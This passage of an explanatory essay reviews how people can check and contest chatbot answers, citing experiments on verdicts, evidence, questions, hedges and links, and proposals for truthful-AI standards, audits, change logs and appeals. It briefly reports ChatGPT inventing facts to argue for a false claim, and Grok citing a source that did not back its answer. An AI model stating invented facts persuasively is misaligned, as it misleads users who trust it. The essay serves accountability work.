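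| A company that sells AI to the US government | The agency that buys it | The same agency | Loss of the contract |
| A developer in China | The regulator | The same regulator | Suspension of the service |
| A large platform in the EU, for how it manages risks | The European Commission | The Commission, then the EU's courts | A fine |
| A fact-checker that has signed the code | Assessors, and readers through complaints | The fact-checking network | A public correction or loss of membership |

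The fact-checkers' system also has weaknesses. Joining is voluntary, and the network can't fine anyone. The Poynter Institute runs the network and owns PolitiFact, one of its members, which is a conflict of interest even with outside assessors. Meta used to pay fact-checkers in the United States to review posts and required them to follow the code, but it ended that programme in 2025, so American fact-checkers now have less to lose if their membership ends.

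Fact-checkers also publish one article for everyone, so a single reader who spots a mistake can get it corrected for all the others. A developer that adopted the same code would find corrections the hardest part to follow, because its chatbot may word the same mistake differently in thousands of private conversations.

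## Which designs let people check and contest a correction?

Most chatbot mistakes happen in private conversations, so the person reading the answer is often the only one who could catch them. The design of the answer can make mistakes easier to catch. Some safeguards seem to have little downside, such as telling the chatbot to inform rather than persuade, having it state its aim, or holding it to accurate claims. Other designs may make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

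### Evidence without a verdict

A chatbot could show people the evidence and leave the conclusion to them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

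Some participants saw only the claims. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, a verdict from ChatGPT with a short explanation, or a ChatGPT argument for each side. A final group saw both the passages and the verdict. The early version of ChatGPT used here judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| What people saw | People's accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
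|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The verdict and the passages helped about equally (74% and 73% correct), but people with the verdict took 1 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for people with the passages. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw it did worse than people who had no help. Showing the passages along with the verdict did not significantly reduce this problem, and it eliminated the time savings.

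Showing people arguments for both sides protected them better from ChatGPT's errors, but it also led them to give up right answers. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim by inventing facts. For example, it supported the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers by stating that he does, although he ranks fifth.

These figures can also be used to estimate how accurate an AI must be before its verdict helps people more than the passages do. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, people score 87*a* + 35(1 − *a*) with its verdict and 79*a* + 54(1 − *a*) with the passages. The two scores are equal when *a* is about 70%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, people would score about 84% with its verdict and 78% with the passages. These estimates are rough because each group had only 16 people, but they suggest that a good chatbot's verdict leaves people with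 more correct beliefs on average, even though people would still accept about two-thirds of its mistakes.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two AIs argued for opposite sides over three rounds. In others, a single AI argued for a side chosen at random. The debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single AI lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views on COVID-19. Among sceptics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

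The comparison is unfair to ordinary chatbots, which are right much more than half the time. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results imply that people ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth, and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched the debate. Chatbots should easily do better than that on settled topics, but perhaps not in the first hours after an attack, so showing both sides, or only the evidence, makes the most sense then.

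Newer experiments confirm that AI explanations make errors harder to catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check claims that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the claims were wrong. People could consult the full article, three relevant passages, or another AI's explanation.

| What people could consult | Average time per fact | Facts accepted as correct | Wrong facts caught (calculated from the averages) |
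|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 41% |

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people with the AI explanation also accepted nearly all the correct facts. The test may underestimate how much AI explanations can help. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but that AI was instructed to justify the answer. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have helped more. Passages can also leave out what a reader needs to judge a long or complicated answer, since they are only a few paragraphs long.

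In *CANDY* (2025), people judging Chinese claims were most accurate when they used GPT-4o and web search together, whatever their level of education. This combination worked better than the one Si and colleagues tested. On claims newer than the model's training data, GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, while people using it with web search were right 77–87% of the time.

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that evidence also teaches people to check claims themselves. The researchers built two versions of a fact-checking system. One gave a verdict with sources, and the other let people explore the evidence step by step and asked for their own judgement along the way. Ten days later, participants judged new claims without the system.

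| Group | Accuracy on the first day | Accuracy on new claims after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with sources | 84% | 61% |
| Guided exploration of evidence | 84% | 59% |
| Own search | 73% | 77% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 61% |

The corrections' effect faded even on claims that people had already seen, where the verdict group's lead over the unrelated-news group shrank from 27 points to 8.

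The people who searched for themselves did best in the end, but this is weak evidence for leaving people to search on their own. Churina and colleagues recruited that group separately, and only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67–75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been better at the task to begin with. Churina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which searching online made people more likely to believe false claims.

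### Questions instead of answers

A chatbot can also ask questions that lead people to find the flaw in an argument. It could ask the man with the apricot seeds how he would tell whether the seeds or the surgery had helped the aunt, instead of explaining that surgery could account for her recovery.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive subjects were logically valid. Participants recognised flawed statements better when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it just gave the explanation or offered no help.

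The AI in this experiment was always right, so the result doesn't show what happens when a question misleads people. A misleading question could be harder to catch than a misleading statement, because it may contain no claim to look up.

Rani and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot asked more guided questions tended to be better at spotting fake news without help, while those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be worse. This is only a correlation in a small study, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

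Questions might also make people more willing to reconsider their beliefs in general. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tested a 12-minute conversation about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. GPT-4.1 asked 200 people to explain the idea, apply it to situations and give their own examples. Another 200 people chatted about something unrelated.

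On a scale from 1 to 7, humility rose by 0.19 points more in the first group, and the difference was the same 14 days later. About 14.5% of that group improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

These are people's ratings of themselves, and after 12 minutes of talking about humility, some may have agreed that "my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" because it seemed like the expected answer. The unchanged result two weeks later makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Mahjabin and Baten also didn't test whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones, which matters because someone who readily changes their mind can also be persuaded of something false.

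### Saying how sure the chatbot is

Chatbots could warn people about doubtful answers with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges made people trust an AI less and answer more accurately themselves. People must therefore have gained more by rejecting the AI's wrong answers than they lost by rejecting its right ones.

Hedges help users only if wrong answers are more likely to get them than correct ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and hedges on 8 of the wrong answers and 9 of the correct ones. Nearly half of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 2 of the other 83, so a user knows which ones to check. If the chatbot hedges on all 100, its hedges don't help the user decide which to check.

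Current evidence suggests that chatbots hedge too little. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its answers. According to research summarised in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models were also less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened cancer patient might therefore learn less about the uncertainty than a curious user would.

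More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more when its uncertainty was marked on individual pieces of text, but they were no better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty about relations within the answer made people less likely to click links or search the web, apparently because they relied on the AI's estimate. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final decision.

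*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a finding that people trusted an AI more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. A chatbot that admits some doubt may seem more honest, so a company could use hedges to win trust that the chatbot's accuracy doesn't justify.

### Links that people can open

Links to sources can work as a safeguard. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, whereas explanations made people rely more on both.

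But people usually don't open links, and most of Grok's fact-checks don't name a source. Even a diligent reader may not find the answer. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims and at least some of it for 93%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from about 80% to 68% where evidence was missing.

A link can also lead to a page that doesn't support the answer, like the NBC report that Grok cited about the Minab video. Quoting the relevant passage next to the answer would let readers compare the two without clicking. Companies could also add a button, like the one Liao and Sundar tested, that checks the answer against other evidence.

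A fact-checking AI can reach the right verdict through poor reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared how LLMs and human experts reason about misused scientific studies, and found that the share of correct verdicts substantially overstates the quality of the models' reasoning. In one example, a model agreed with the expert's verdict but also cited a fallacy that the expert had not identified. Such a difference is not always a mistake, because a claim can be wrong for more than one reason. But anyone who tests a fact-checking AI should examine its reasoning as well as how often its verdicts are correct.

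### A standard for truthful AI

All of these designs leave the checking to users, who often lack the time or knowledge to do it. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed holding AI systems to a standard that other people enforce.

This standard would require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a contemporary AI should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Telling a user in 2026 that apricot seeds cure cancer would clearly qualify, but telling a user in 1975 that bacteria don't cause ulcers would not, because the evidence available then seemed to support that claim. The standard could become stricter as AI improves.

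Evans and colleagues chose to judge an AI's statements rather than its sincerity. Nobody has a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs, and a rule against saying things it doesn't believe could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. Judging statements also avoids the need to prove that somebody was harmed.

One proposal is to create two kinds of institution. Certification bodies would test whether a system is reliably truthful, including before its release. Adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements that someone has challenged. The developer would be responsible for falsehoods caused by poor training, and the business using the model for those caused by its own instructions.

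The standard doesn't cover paltering (misleading people with true statements) because Evans and colleagues thought a ban on it would be too vague to enforce fairly. As a partial remedy, users could ask a truthful AI whether a neutral third party would consider its earlier answer misleading. This works only if the AI answers that question truthfully.

Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for propaganda or censorship. Even without capture, official ideas of truth could harden and make mistakes hard to correct. An adjudicator in the early 1980s might have ruled that Marshall and Warren's theory of ulcers was a negligent falsehood. To reduce these risks, Evans and colleagues would target only egregious falsehoods, let AI systems present unconventional theories, and avoid tying new rulings too closely to old ones.

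These precautions help, but they depend on the people who run the certifying bodies. It would be safer to have several certifiers that publish their reasons, and to let courts review their decisions.

### Audits, change logs and appeals

Parts of such a system already exist.

| Safeguard | What exists today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Outside tests by journalists and nonprofits, and yearly audits of large platforms under EU law | Regular audits of chatbots' accuracy by people who can see their instructions |
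| Public logs of changed instructions | Some system prompts from Anthropic and xAI | A way to confirm that the logs are complete and up to date |
| Appeals | Complaints about removed or demoted posts in the EU, and Community Notes on Grok's public answers | A way to get a chatbot's private answer reviewed and corrected |

Outside tests, such as NPR's test of foreign propaganda, can reveal common errors, but an auditor who could read the system prompt would be more likely to find a slant that affects only a few subjects. The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act examine whether a platform meets its legal duties, not whether a chatbot's answers are true.

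A change log would let people link a new instruction to a sudden shift in a chatbot's answers. Somebody independent needs to check the log, because xAI's published prompts left out one of the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts. Some instructions need to stay secret, such as those that would help people get around safety measures, but an auditor could still read them and confirm that they don't slant the chatbot's answers.

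Appeals are the least developed of the three. In the EU, someone whose post a platform removes or demotes can complain to the platform, which can't use software alone to decide the complaint, and can then go to an independent dispute body. These rights don't cover a false answer in a private chat, because it isn't a decision about anyone's post. The user can press a thumbs-down button, but the company doesn't have to reply, and volunteers don't rate the answer as they rate Community Notes.

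A proper appeal would need a person to review the answer and its sources, reply with reasons, and correct the chatbot's answers to other people if the complaint was justified. Companies with hundreds of millions of users couldn't do this for every complaint, but they could group complaints about the same claim and start with those where a mistake could cause serious harm. They would need to judge complaints by their evidence rather than their number, or people who sell apricot seeds could get an answer changed by filing many complaints.

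### One false claim, two chatbots

Suppose the man who believes that apricot seeds cure cancer asks two chatbots about them. One gives only verdicts, while the other combines the features described here.

| | Verdict-only chatbot | Chatbot with combined features |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | The claim is false | The seeds can cause cyanide poisoning, and the claim is false |
| When he mentions his aunt | Repeats that the claim is false | Asks what other treatment she had |
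| Evidence | None | Quotes from the drug trial and a poisoning warning, with links |
| Certainty | The same confident tone throughout | Very sure about the poison, less sure why his aunt recovered |
| What he can check | Nothing, unless he searches for it himself | The quotes, their sources and the chatbot's published instructions |
| Whom he can challenge | Only the chatbot | The chatbot, a human reviewer at the company, then an independent body |

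The second chatbot still gives a verdict, and it gives the warning first. He might eat the seeds that evening, so leaving him to weigh the evidence alone would be irresponsible. The chatbot asks about his aunt afterwards, when the question can help him understand why her recovery proves so little.

Both chatbots might persuade him equally well when they are right. But suppose each tells him, wrongly, that a handful of seeds a day is harmless. He has no particular reason to doubt the first chatbot, but the second quotes the poisoning warning, which contradicts the claim, so he may notice the mistake even if he never opens a link. He can then send the answer and the warning to the reviewer, who can correct the mistake for everyone else who asks. If the company refuses, he can take the evidence to the independent body.

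The second conversation takes longer, and he might give up before he reaches the quotes. He may also miss the mistake after reading them, since Si and colleagues found that adding passages to a wrong verdict didn't significantly help people reject it. The appeal matters partly because the company can still correct the answer and warn him if one of the next thousand people catches the mistake.
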